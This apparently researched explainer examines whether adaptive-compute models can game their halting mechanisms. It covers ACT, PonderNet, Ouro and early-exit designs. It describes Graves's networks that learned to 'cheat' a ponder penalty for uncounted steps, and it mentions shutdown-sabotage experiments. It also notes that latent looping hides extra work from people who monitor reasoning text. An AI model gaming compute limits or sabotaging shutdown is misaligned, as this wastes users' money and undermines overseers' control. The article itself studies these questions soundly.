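# Can a model game its own halting mechanism to buy extra thinking time?

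## What is a halting mechanism, and what would count as gaming it?

A halting mechanism determines when an AI model stops computing and gives its answer. The simplest neural networks don't need one because they pass every input through the same layers once, using as much computation on a trivial question as on a hard one. Over the past decade, researchers have built models whose running time varies with the input, hoping to use little computation on easy cases and more on difficult ones. These models need a way to decide when to stop, and the decision usually depends on things the model itself computes or writes. Training might therefore produce a model that skews the decision and so gets more computation than its designers intended.

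### Four kinds of stop

A looped model is a language model that applies the same block of layers to its own internal state several times, and each pass is one step. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) describes a halting mechanism with two parts. The first, the halting head, is a small trained unit that reads the state after each step and outputs a probability of stopping there. The second, the exit rule, adds up these probabilities and ends the work on a token (a word or a piece of one) once the total reaches a threshold, for example 90%.

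Training determines how the head behaves, but people choose the threshold, and their choice matters a good deal. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) keeps the weights of Ouro, a released looped model with four steps, fixed and compares its built-in head with an added probe that predicts whether the answer will change again. Under a strict limit on lost accuracy, the probe saved about 5 percentage points more of the four-step budget than the head did, but when the limit was looser, the head saved about 2 points more.

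The model influences the halting decision through the state that the head reads. The head also influences the model during training. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) points out that the head's probabilities typically set how much each step's prediction counts towards the error that training reduces. The network therefore learns its internal states and when to stop at the same time.

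An early-exit network is an ordinary stack of layers, none of them repeated, with extra classifiers partway up. It answers from the first classifier that is confident enough. *ExitLUT* (2026) splits each exit into a classifier, which scores the possible answers, and a policy, which conventionally compares a confidence figure with a fixed threshold. The threshold again comes from outside the model; in the common scheme that *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) describes, the user specifies it. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) also covers rules that wait for several classifiers to agree. Under either kind of rule, the model can affect when it exits through the outputs of its own classifiers. If their confidence never reached the threshold, or they never agreed, the network would run to its last layer on every input.

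Reasoning models think in text, writing thinking tokens before the answer and closing them with an end-of-thinking token. They have no separate halting unit, and the closing token is produced like any other. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes this process for language models in general: the text so far determines the model's state, the state determines a score for every possible next token, and a selection procedure, often partly random, picks one. The model has a very large influence on when thinking ends, because its scores make the closing token more or less likely at each point and everything it has already written affects those scores.

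Developers still have some control over how long a model thinks. In Anthropic's older *extended thinking* scheme, the developer set a maximum number of thinking tokens. In the newer one, described in *Steering thinking*, Claude models decide whether a request needs thinking and how much. The developer can choose an effort level, which Anthropic calls "soft guidance", but the model determines the actual length, up to a hard cap on thinking and answer combined.

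Agents, which are models that work through long tasks by calling tools such as a command line, decide when the whole job is finished. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes evaluation software called Inspect, and UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* page describes a loop that runs until the model calls a tool named "submit". If the model stops using tools without submitting, the software prompts it to continue or submit. This software around the agent, called the harness, can also enforce limits on time, messages, tokens or money. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* recommends them because a model may get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing. The decision to submit is entirely the model's, but it can't change one of these limits without interfering with the software that enforces it.

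### What one more step is worth

We can't judge whether a model ran too long without some idea of how long it should have run. The standard approach is to take another step only if its expected gain outweighs the time and compute it uses. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a theory of rational metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason, in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) trace the idea to 1968, when Matheson described the choice of computations in decision-theoretic terms and I. J. Good independently suggested controlling a chess program's search that way.

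De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the formula. For an agent with beliefs b, the value of a computation c is

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | b′) − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) ] − cost(c)

where b′ stands for the agent's beliefs after the computation and U(a) for the usefulness of taking action a. The bracket compares the best action available after thinking with the best one available now. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats stopping as one more available action, with a value of exactly zero, so that thinking ends when everything else on offer is worth no more than that.

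For example, suppose a looped model can run up to four steps, and its accuracy on some class of questions is 0.60 after one step, 0.75 after two, 0.80 after three and 0.81 after four. Each right answer adds 1 to the score, and each step subtracts 0.04. One extra step per question therefore lowers the score as much as losing four right answers per hundred questions.

| Steps run | Accuracy | Gain from the latest step | Net value at 0.04 a step | Net value at price zero |
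|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | – | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The best stop is step three, because the fourth step adds one point of accuracy but uses compute valued at four points. If there were no penalty for extra steps, the best stop would be step four, even with the same model and questions. Always running all four steps is therefore wasteful only when there is such a penalty. If the model was trained without one, it has learned the correct behaviour for its training objective.

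Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal policy's expected number of computations cannot exceed the benefit of perfect information divided by the penalty per computation. In the example, certainty would add 0.40 to the accuracy after step one, so with a penalty of 0.04 per step, the limit is ten further steps on average. With a penalty of 0.01 it is forty, and with no penalty there is no limit.

Comparing each step only with its own penalty can instead lead to stopping too early. Hay and colleagues also note that a policy that looks only one computation ahead tends to do this, since it often takes more than one to change a decision. If the accuracies were 0.60, 0.62 and 0.80, the second step would add less accuracy than its 0.04 penalty, but continuing to the third would still raise the net value from 0.56 to 0.68.

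Practical halting mechanisms contain this trade-off in some form. *Beyond Greedy Exits*, a 2025 paper on early-exit networks, describes the exit threshold as directly influencing the balance between compute and accuracy. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), Ouro's designers went further with a second stage of training, in which they froze the rest of the network and fitted the head to the marginal benefit of one more step.

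Agents can also learn when to stop from an explicit penalty on each step, though unevenly. In *Dynamic Thinker*, Wang (2025) gave a search agent a "finish search" action and penalized every step it took on small packing puzzles. As the penalty rose from 0.0001 to 0.002, the length of its searches fell from 7.9 steps to 3.0. In a variant with a bonus for a perfect packing, the length stayed near seven steps over most of the penalty range, which is reasonable if the bonus made searching more valuable. At the highest penalty it dropped to 3.8, and the agent did worse than a version with a fixed search length.

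How much a computation helps also depends on how competent the agent already is. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, subtracted a penalty for each decision from the scores of agents learning Atari games. In Breakout, the agent halved its decision rate within the first million decisions, when it could not yet play well and deciding added little to its score. As it improved, it went back to deciding more often. Language models may respond less to incentives. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that reasoning models dividing a token budget among tasks respond only weakly to the points at stake.

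### Who pays for the extra steps

Extra computation costs money even when training doesn't penalize it. Users of Claude pay for all of its thinking, even when they see only a summary or nothing, and in a sample usage record from Anthropic, thinking accounts for 312 of 348 output tokens. Long runs can also slow the service for everyone else, because computers process many tokens together and, as Wu and colleagues explain, a batch keeps running until its slowest token has stopped.

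Looped models also raise an oversight concern, because they do their additional computation in what Popescu and colleagues call latent space, the network's internal numbers, where a reasoning model would write more text. Someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning therefore has no extra text to read when a looped model runs longer. This would matter little if the extra steps were idle, but it matters more if they do work that nobody asked for.

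### Three grades of failure

Models can overrun for quite different reasons, and "gaming" is a fair word for only some of them.

The mildest case is degenerate halting, in which stopping no longer depends on the input, so the model always runs to the maximum or always stops at once. This is a training artefact and need not involve any tendency to seek extra compute, since a model that always stops at once uses as little as possible. The evidence would be that stopping times have the same distribution for easy and hard inputs, and that this distribution changes when the designers alter the training loss. The matching distributions are not enough alone, because always running to step four was the right policy in the example when extra steps carried no penalty. Experimenters can help distinguish the two cases with forced exits, in which they override the halting mechanism, make the model answer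 at each step in turn, and check whether the later steps improve the answers.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward in a way the designers did not want. Applied to a compute budget, it means the model learned to run long because training rewarded running long. The conditions for this are fairly common. De Sabbata and colleagues note that standard reward models, which stand in for human preferences during training, push language models towards longer chains of reasoning and need correcting for it. To show this kind of failure, one would train the same model with and without the suspected incentive and find that it overruns only with the incentive, with no matching gain in the quality the designers cared about.

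That explanation doesn't require the model to contain any information about the stopping rule, only to have a habit that happened to earn reward. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the same distinction for deception, and suggests that behaviour training rewarded by accident, such as appearing convincing to an automated grader, is probably a reflex rather than a strategy.

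Strategic manipulation also requires the model to act on a representation of the stopping rule in order to change when the rule fires. For example, a looped model might encode information about what its halting head responds to, and shift its internal state to keep the stopping probability low while it continues working. To establish this, an experimenter would have to find the representation, alter it, and show that the stopping time changes as a result. The effect should also depend on how much the extra computation helps with the task. If more steps could not help and the model ran longer anyway, manipulation would be a poor explanation.

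Shkolnikov's analysis of deception shows that it takes many inferences to get from an output to a strategy, and the analysis applies fairly easily to stopping. A chain of thought may be long because of random token selection, even though the model's scores favoured ending it. Scores that favour continuing may do so for reasons unrelated to any benefit from extra time. Even a preference that does track the benefit may come from the prompt or from patterns in the training data. In that case the model did not originate the strategy, though it may still do harm with it.

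Researchers have made this sort of mistake in related work. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) discuss experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, apparently to preserve themselves. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to incentives for finishing the task. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that many claims about scheming AI rely on anecdotes, and that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions. A story about a model that thought for an hour over a simple sum would be this kind of anecdote.

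Heavy use of compute therefore doesn't establish any of the three, because even a perfect stopping policy sometimes runs for a very long time. Hay and colleagues construct a case with two options, one of which succeeds half the time while the other succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy keeps simulating the uncertain option as long as its numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. The policy eventually stops with probability one, but no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough.

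A wrong answer after a long run also doesn't prove that the run was a waste, because the model has to judge the value of continuing before it knows the outcome. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) makes this point and proposes a cleaner measurement: hold the model and the question fixed, and assign the reasoning budget at random. If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra computation is useful on average, even though some long attempts fail. If accuracy stays flat, the overrun needs an explanation, which could be a training artefact just as well as deliberate gaming.

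## How does a network learn when to stop?

If training rewarded long runs, a long run needs no special explanation, so we start with the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. In most designs, extra steps can lower one part of the loss, while another part penalizes them. Some designs have no such penalty. It also matters whether the halting head reads the same internal state that produces the answer, because if it does, training can shape that state to suit both halting and answering.

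### A running total with a price on each step

Most later designs build on a method called Adaptive Computation Time. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed it for networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state from each item to the next. Graves let the network update its state several times on one item before moving on. After each update, a halting unit computes

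hₙ = σ(W·sₙ + b)

where sₙ is the state after n steps, W and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network keeps a running total of these values and stops at the first step N where the total reaches 0.99.

It then takes a weighted average of the answers from all the steps it ran. Each step before the last has its own hₙ as its weight, and the last step gets the remainder R, so the weights add up to 1. If the unit outputs 0.3 every time, the running total is 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, so the network stops at step four and the weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

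For each item, the loss is

loss = task error + τ(N + R)

Minimizing the task error encourages extra steps when later answers are better than earlier ones. The second term is the ponder cost, multiplied by τ, which sets how heavily extra steps are penalized. Graves added this term because a network without it tends to ponder each input for as long as possible, which delays predictions and the errors that come with them.

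N changes in whole steps, so gradient descent, which relies on small smooth changes, can't reduce it directly. Graves treats N as constant and trains the network to shrink R instead. Raising any of the earlier values shrinks R, and raising them enough makes the total cross the threshold a step sooner. In the example, the ponder cost is 4.1 before multiplying by τ. If the unit output 0.33 each time, the total would reach 0.99 at step three and the ponder cost would fall to 3.34.

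The penalty for extra steps is hard to choose, and Graves found the network's behaviour quite sensitive to it. One test task was to decide whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Networks without extra steps got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With extra steps and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%.

The halting unit and the layer that produces the answer receive the same state as input. Designers can limit the halting unit to part of that state by fixing some of its weights at zero.

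In a footnote, Graves also reports a clear case of gaming. Networks learned to "cheat" when trained with a more natural penalty, the expected number of steps, which treats hₙ as the chance of stopping at step n once the network gets there. They set the first value just below the threshold, output zero for a while, and then output a value high enough to stop. For example, a network that outputs 0.98 at step one, zero at steps two to nine, and 1 at step ten runs for ten steps, but the expected number is only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10, or about 1.2.

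The tenth answer would have a weight of only 0.02 in the average, so the networks made their late outputs much larger than their early ones. At that weight, an output a hundred times as large as the first would count about twice as much.

This is reward hacking, since the networks got compute that the penalty didn't count. It isn't evidence of strategic manipulation, because gradient descent could find these values even if the network doesn't represent the threshold anywhere. Graves avoided the problem by penalizing N + R, which counts every step the network runs.

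### A loss at every step and a prior over steps

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, changed what the halting unit's output means. In PonderNet, λₙ is the probability of stopping at step n given that the network has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly step n is therefore

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

If there is a maximum number of steps, the last step can take whatever probability remains. At test time, the network stops at each step n with probability λₙ. When it stops, it gives that step's answer, so the number of steps can vary between runs on the same input.

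The loss is

loss = Σₙ pₙ × (error at step n) + β × KL(p ‖ prior)

The first part of the loss rewards extra steps that improve the prediction. If step three predicts better than step one, the network can lower its loss by moving halting probability from step one to step three. Because each prediction has its own error, making a late output very large no longer helps.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The prior is geometric, with the same chance λ of stopping at each step, and its average is 1/λ steps if there is no maximum. This term penalizes running either longer or shorter than the prior. Banino and colleagues chose this so that the network would give some probability to every length and so explore them, and they argue that minimizing steps isn't necessarily a good objective.

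The prior was a fairly loose constraint. On the same odd-or-even task, a network trained with a prior averaging ten steps used about three. Only a prior averaging roughly one step failed. Banino and colleagues also trained a network on inputs with up to 48 nonzero numbers and tested it on inputs with 49 to 96. The network increased its running time to about five steps, which was clearly useful, and was almost always right.

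PonderNet uses a single function to produce the answer, the next state and the stopping probability. As in Graves's design, the halting decision therefore comes from the same computation as the answer.

### Ouro's gate and its two stages

Ouro, the looped language model, uses PonderNet's probabilities with a different prior and exit rule. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call Ouro's halting head an exit gate in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. At each of up to four steps, the gate reads the hidden state from the block's final layer, which the model also uses to predict the next token.

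In the first stage, Zhu and colleagues train the gate and the language model together. For each token the loss is

loss = Σₜ pₜ × (prediction error at step t) − β × H(p)

where H is entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the four steps. The prediction error pays for later steps whenever they predict better. The entropy term is equivalent to a uniform prior over steps, so it charges for concentrating on any one step, whether the first or the last. Nothing in this stage charges for compute as such.

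Zhu and colleagues include the entropy term because, they say, the gate would otherwise drift towards always using the last step. Four equally likely steps have an entropy of about 1.39, so with β at 0.05, its value for most of the training, the term differs by only about 0.07, in the units of the prediction error, between spreading evenly and always choosing one step. A larger advantage for the last step would outweigh it.

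With the language model frozen for the second stage, Zhu and colleagues measure how much the latest step reduced the prediction error on each token, counting any increase as zero. Calling this improvement I, they compute a target probability of continuing:

w = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

The gate then learns to match w. The target is to continue if the step just finished brought an improvement above 0.005, so this threshold acts as a penalty on the extra step. Because the target uses the last step's improvement to estimate whether the next step is worth running, the gate could stop too early, like the one-step-ahead policies discussed earlier.

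With the published numbers, the signal to stop is also surprisingly weak. If the latest step brought no improvement, w is σ(−0.25), or about 0.44, so the gate's target probability of stopping is only 0.56. A gate that output 0.56 at every step would reach a total of 0.81 after two steps and 0.92 after three. Under an exit rule that requires a total of 0.9, the model would run three steps on a token that needed only one.

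Because the language model is frozen in the second stage, it can't learn to game the gate there; only the gate adapts. In the first stage, the two learn together, so training can change the hidden state in ways that affect the gate. If a later test found that Ouro's hidden states kept the gate's stopping probability low, the cause would have to be the first stage or training after the second.

### One head under several exit rules

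Ouro stops once the summed exit probability reaches a threshold q. The step where it stops can be quite far from the average step that the same probabilities imply.

For example, suppose the stopping probability is 0.3 at each of the first three steps, and the fourth takes the rest.

| Step | Probability of stopping if reached | Probability of stopping exactly here | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
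| 1 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 | 0.657 |
| 4 | takes the rest | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 | 1.000 |

The predicted steps are the average number that PonderNet's random stopping would run, which is 1 × 0.300 + 2 × 0.210 + 3 × 0.147 + 4 × 0.343, or about 2.53. A rule with q at 50% stops at step two every time, because the total there is 0.51. A rule with q at 90% runs all four steps every time, because the total after step three is only 0.657. The spent steps are therefore two or four, depending on the value of q that someone chose after training.

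The 90% rule explains the whole difference between the head's prediction of 2.5 steps and the four steps the model ran, so the difference isn't evidence of gaming. For the model to stop at step three under that rule, the head would have to output about 0.54 at each step instead of 0.3.

The gap could be wider. A gate that output 0.89 at step one and zero at steps two and three would predict 1.33 steps but still run all four under the 90% rule. This is much like the trick in Graves's footnote, but Ouro's training gives the gate no obvious reason to learn it. The threshold q doesn't appear in the loss of either stage, and in the first stage the fourth step's prediction would count for only 11% of the prediction error. Graves's network was trained with the threshold in place, so it could learn to exploit it.

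Changing the rule between training and use can have the same effect. In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) used reinforcement learning, mostly on control and robotics tasks, to train a halting head that decides how many times to refine the state before each action. The head reads the same state as the part that chooses the action. Training rewards extra steps that lead to better actions and penalizes the expected number of steps. Graves gave up this penalty, but Salla and Stepputtis's policy acts on the output of one step instead of an average, so it can't gain by inflating a late output.

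During training, this policy stops at each step with the probability the head outputs. During evaluation, it stops at the first step where that probability exceeds 0.5. If the head always output 0.3, the policy would average 2.53 steps out of four in training but run all four in evaluation.

Salla and Stepputtis also prove that a stopping rule should depend on the situation. Suppose 10% of situations need eight steps and the rest need only one. An ideal policy averages 1.7 steps and loses nothing. Any schedule that ignores the situation and averages no more than 1.7 steps must do worse, even if it stops at random. Their proof assumes a policy that can already identify which situations are hard, but a real halting head has to learn this from results.

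### Learning the value of stopping

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network of the same name for puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. The network works in segments, each of which ends with a complete answer. After each segment, its halting head estimates one value for stopping and one for continuing, and the network stops if the value for stopping is higher.

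The head learns by Q-learning, a method for estimating the reward that will follow each available action. Stopping earns 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Continuing earns nothing immediately, so its target is the larger of the two values at the next segment:

- target for stopping = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0
- target for continuing = max(next value of stopping, next value of continuing)

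At the last permitted segment, only the next value of stopping counts. Wang and colleagues sometimes draw a random minimum number of segments so that the head trains on long runs as well as short ones.

The training targets reward a higher chance of a correct answer later, with no penalty for the extra segments used to reach it. If the model has an 80% chance of being correct now and an 81% chance after ten more segments, the targets favour continuing. This is the earlier example with the penalty per step set to zero.

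Even so, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) notes that training runs averaged fewer than two of a possible 16 segments on a set of hard Sudokus. One likely reason is that continuing can't improve an answer that is already right. The two values are then nearly equal, so a small error in the estimates is enough to trigger a stop.

The head reads the high-level state, which also produces the answer. It is used mainly in training, where the program replaces a puzzle with a fresh one when the model stops on it. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the model runs all 16 segments at test time. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) found that the released evaluation code ignores the learned stopping decision, so every puzzle in a batch runs for the same number of segments. A full-length run in that code is therefore no evidence about what the head learned.

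Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model simplifies the design considerably. Estimating the value of continuing required running the network a second time at every training step, so Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped it. The remaining loss, which *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) writes out in full, is

loss = prediction error + BCE(q, 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0)

where q is the head's output and BCE, or binary cross-entropy, penalizes wrong predictions of a yes-or-no outcome. The head now predicts only whether the current answer is right, and training moves on when it puts the probability above one half. Accuracy on the hard Sudokus was 87.4%, compared with 86.1% for a version that kept the value of continuing, which Jolicoeur-Martineau doesn't consider a significant difference. Removing the stopping decision altogether hurt performance on new puzzles, probably because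 the model then spent too much training time on the same examples.

The halting term in this loss neither rewards nor penalizes extra steps, because it only scores the head's accuracy. The head's input is the internal form of the current answer, which the output layer also uses to produce the visible answer. Such a head would be a poor way to save compute on a puzzle that the model will never solve, because an accurate head keeps the probability of success low and the model runs to the maximum number of steps. The model would use the most compute on the puzzles where it helps least, even though it has no tendency to seek more.

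The original head's value of stopping contains much the same information. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes that value as an approximation of the current solution's expected quality. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) presents a related model that does use its head at test time. Stopping that model when its value of stopping exceeded one half worked about as well as comparing that value with the value of continuing.

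After training, designers can also add a penalty for continuing. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) describes a small language model that has the same two scores and adds a fixed bonus of 0.35 to the stopping score at test time. This has much the same effect as a penalty for continuing, but the model has had no opportunity to learn a way around the bonus because it is absent during training.

### Stopping on confidence

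An early-exit network can do without a halting head. In symbols, the confidence rule described earlier stops at the first exit n where

maxₖ pₙ(k) ≥ θ

where pₙ(k) is the probability that exit n gives to answer k, and θ is the threshold. The training loss is typically a weighted sum of the errors at the different exits, with weights that the designers fix in advance. This loss neither pays for running longer nor charges for it.

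The weights do affect how good the early answers are. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Bae and colleagues on a language model with two loops and an exit after each. Raising the weight on the first exit from 0.01 to 0.05 improved its accuracy from 42.1% to 46.0%, and slightly improved the final exit's too. At a weight of 0.30, the first exit reached 48.5%, but the final exit fell from 52.6% to 52.2%. Putting little weight on early exits therefore makes the early answers worse, and the network may well run longer as a result.

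Here the stopping signal and the answer are the same numbers, so to run longer, the network would have to assign its answer less confidence than it could justify, which the training loss penalizes. With the standard loss, lowering the probability of a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.85 raises the error from about 0.05 to 0.16. The output of a separate halting head is not directly tied to the quality of the answer in this way.

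Zhu and colleagues also tried stopping Ouro when its hidden state changed by less than a set amount from one step to the next, a rule that doesn't use confidence either. It needs no trained gate, and at an average of two to three steps its accuracy was within 1 to 2 percentage points of the fully trained gate's.

### Asking for more steps

In the designs so far, the network stops when some signal rises high enough. In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to signal for more time. They placed pause tokens, which carry no content, after each real token. Each pause allowed more computation before the model predicted the next word. The model could produce a special "don't know" output, which postponed its answer to the following pause.

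Let dᵢ be the probability of "don't know" at step i, and tᵢ the probability the model gives to the correct word if it answers there. The probability of answering at step i is

sᵢ = d₁ × d₂ × … × dᵢ₋₁ × (1 − dᵢ)

with "don't know" ruled out at the last step. The loss is

loss = −log Σᵢ sᵢ × γᵢ × tᵢ

where γᵢ is a discount for late answers. Better predictions at later steps pay for waiting, and the discount charges for it. Galashov and colleagues show that training raises the probability of "don't know" exactly when the expected discounted accuracy of waiting is higher than that of answering now. With a discount of 1% per step, waiting one step is worthwhile only if it raises a probability of 0.50 to more than about 0.505.

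The main experiments used no discount, so the models were not penalized for waiting, but they still answered early on many tokens. Without a discount, training favors an early answer only where later steps would make the prediction worse, so some of the extra steps were presumably harmful. Adding the 1% discount made the models answer noticeably earlier, with only a small loss in prediction quality.

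The requests also tracked the benefit of waiting, though rather weakly. The rank correlation between the probability of "don't know" and the improvement at the next step was 0.38, 0.16 and 0.27 at the first three steps. A high overall request rate would be poor evidence of anything, because Galashov and colleagues set the initial probability of "don't know" to about 90% so that the model would learn to use it.

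When the experimenters cut models off at random steps during training, the models learned to request more time than before. Galashov and colleagues suggest this happened because these models predicted less well and so had more reason to output "don't know". That explanation is simpler than supposing the models were trying to secure compute under an uncertain deadline, though models that were doing so might behave the same way.

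In this design, the model requests more time by producing "don't know", which comes from the same state and layer as its words rather than from a separate halting head. The model therefore has about as much influence over the request as over its answer. In these experiments, however, the request couldn't get the model extra compute. Galashov and colleagues always inserted the full number of pauses, usually three per token, and the request only determined which step's answer counted. They describe a version in which the number of pauses would vary, but leave it to future work.

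## Why do trained halting heads end up always running long or always stopping at once?

In most looped models, the halting head's probabilities also weight each step's prediction in the training loss. A step that predicts slightly better than the others gets more probability, so it gets more training and improves its predictions further relative to the others'. This feedback can push the head towards the last step or the first, depending largely on which predicts better early in training.

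### The collapse in two steps

Take a looped model with at most two steps. Let p be the probability of stopping at step one, and let L₁ and L₂ be the prediction errors at the two steps. Leaving out any entropy term, the loss is

loss = p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₂

The slope of this loss with respect to p is L₁ − L₂. If step two has the lower error, the slope is positive, so training lowers p. Step two's error then has more weight in the loss, the network adapts more to running twice, and L₂ tends to fall further below L₁. The wider gap pushes p down harder, and nothing in the loss stops it before zero. If step one has the lower error, the same feedback pushes p up to one.

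Designers can add a penalty c for running the second step, and an entropy bonus with weight b for keeping both options open:

loss = p × L₁ + (1 − p) × (L₂ + c) − b × H(p)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The slope is now

L₁ − L₂ − c + b × log(p / (1 − p))

and setting it to zero gives the best value of p:

p = σ((L₂ − L₁ + c) / b)

Suppose L₁ is 2.0 and L₂ is 1.8, so the second step improves the prediction by 0.2. With b at 0.1 and no penalty, p is σ(−2), or about 0.12. A penalty of 0.3 raises p to σ(1), or about 0.73.

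| Entropy weight b | p with no penalty | p with a penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Without the entropy bonus, p always goes to 0 or 1, and the penalty only determines which. Committing to the better step makes sense only once the two errors are final, and during training they are still changing. If more training would have let the second step improve the prediction by 0.5, a head that has already abandoned that step will never learn to use it.

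The bonus keeps p away from 0 and 1 for given errors, but p can still move close to either one as the errors change. With b at 0.1 and no penalty, p falls from 0.12 to 0.02 if the gap widens from 0.2 to 0.4. With a much larger bonus, such as b at 1, p stays close to one half whatever the errors are, so the head hardly responds to the input.

### Drift to the last step

Zhu and colleagues describe this feedback in Ouro. Later steps usually predict better, at least up to some depth, so training moves probability towards them. Those steps then receive more of the training signal and their errors drop further, so training moves still more probability to them, until the head always runs the maximum number of steps. Ouro's loss includes an entropy term to prevent this.

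It doesn't make the model save compute, though. The formula extends to any number of steps. With no penalty, the best probability for step t is proportional to exp(−Lₜ/b). Two steps with nearly equal errors therefore get nearly equal probability, even if one comes much later and uses far more compute.

Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight steps and an entropy weight of 0.1, but cut these to four steps and 0.05 after training became unstable. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) later retried the eight-step setup while developing a simpler training recipe. The prediction error stopped improving after the third or fourth step, and each of steps five to eight changed it by about 0.01 or less. Yet the head spread its probability evenly over steps four to eight. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since a difference of 0.01 with b at 0.1 makes one step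 only about 10% more likely than another. The entropy bonus itself led the model to use nearly worthless steps.

Graves used a simpler protection against very long runs early in training, before the network had learned to use its halting unit. He set the unit's initial bias to 1, which on its own gives a halting value of about 0.73 and so stops the network after two steps. He also capped runs, usually at 100 steps. The trained networks settled far below this cap, so it mattered mainly early in training.

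### Collapse to the first step

Marchenko and colleagues had the opposite problem when they trained a four-step model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Early in training, the head learned to exit after the first step. The later steps then stopped contributing to training, and the model continued as an ordinary network without loops.

They tried four entropy weights without a warm-up, the common practice of starting with a very small learning rate and raising it gradually. The probabilities below are for stopping at step one. An update is one adjustment of the model's weights.

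| Entropy weight | Peak probability | Probability after 5,000 to 6,000 updates | Prediction error after 2,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | run ended at update 2,267, still at 1.00 | 2.38 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 2.36 |
| 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 2.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 2.59 |

At weights of 0.10 and 0.15, the head collapsed but recovered by about update 1,000. At 0.50 it never collapsed, but the prediction error was noticeably higher. With a warm-up of 1,000 updates, the head never came near collapse at 0.15. At 0.05 it stayed near 0.9 for about 500 updates and recovered by about update 1,500. Marchenko and colleagues therefore used the warm-up and a weight of 0.15. They trained each configuration only once, so the exact boundary between recovery and permanent collapse is uncertain.

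The prediction error did not reveal the collapse. After 2,000 updates, the collapsed model's error was 2.38, between the 2.36 and 2.39 of the two models that had recovered, probably because the later steps contribute little so early in training. They contribute much more by the end. The finished looped model solved 83% of a set of school maths problems using all four steps, while a network of the same size without loops, trained on the same data, solved 69%.

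If the first step wins, a likely reason is that a barely trained block makes its own output worse when it runs again. Suppose L₂ is 0.3 higher than L₁ at this stage. In the two-step model, p is then 0.998 when b is 0.05, 0.88 when b is 0.15, and 0.65 when b is 0.50. At p = 0.998, the second step has about 0.25% of the weight in the loss, so it has little chance of catching up. At p = 0.88, it has 12%, which may be enough for it to improve and regain probability. A warm-up could help similarly by keeping the head from moving far before the later steps become useful.

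In another experiment, Marchenko and colleagues saw later steps start at a disadvantage. They ran the whole stack of layers in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an ordinary pretrained language model, three times. Predictions were slightly worse after the second and third passes than after the first. Mixing some of the original input back in before each repeat reversed this.

Collapse can also remove a step from the middle. In one version of the converted model, the head stopped using the second of the three steps, and that step's error rose to about 10. Marchenko and colleagues fixed this by mixing 5% equal weighting into the weights on the prediction errors, so every step kept at least 1.67% of the weight, however little probability the head gave it. The exit rule still used the head's own probabilities. This breaks the feedback directly, because a step still gets some training even if the head no longer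 stops there.

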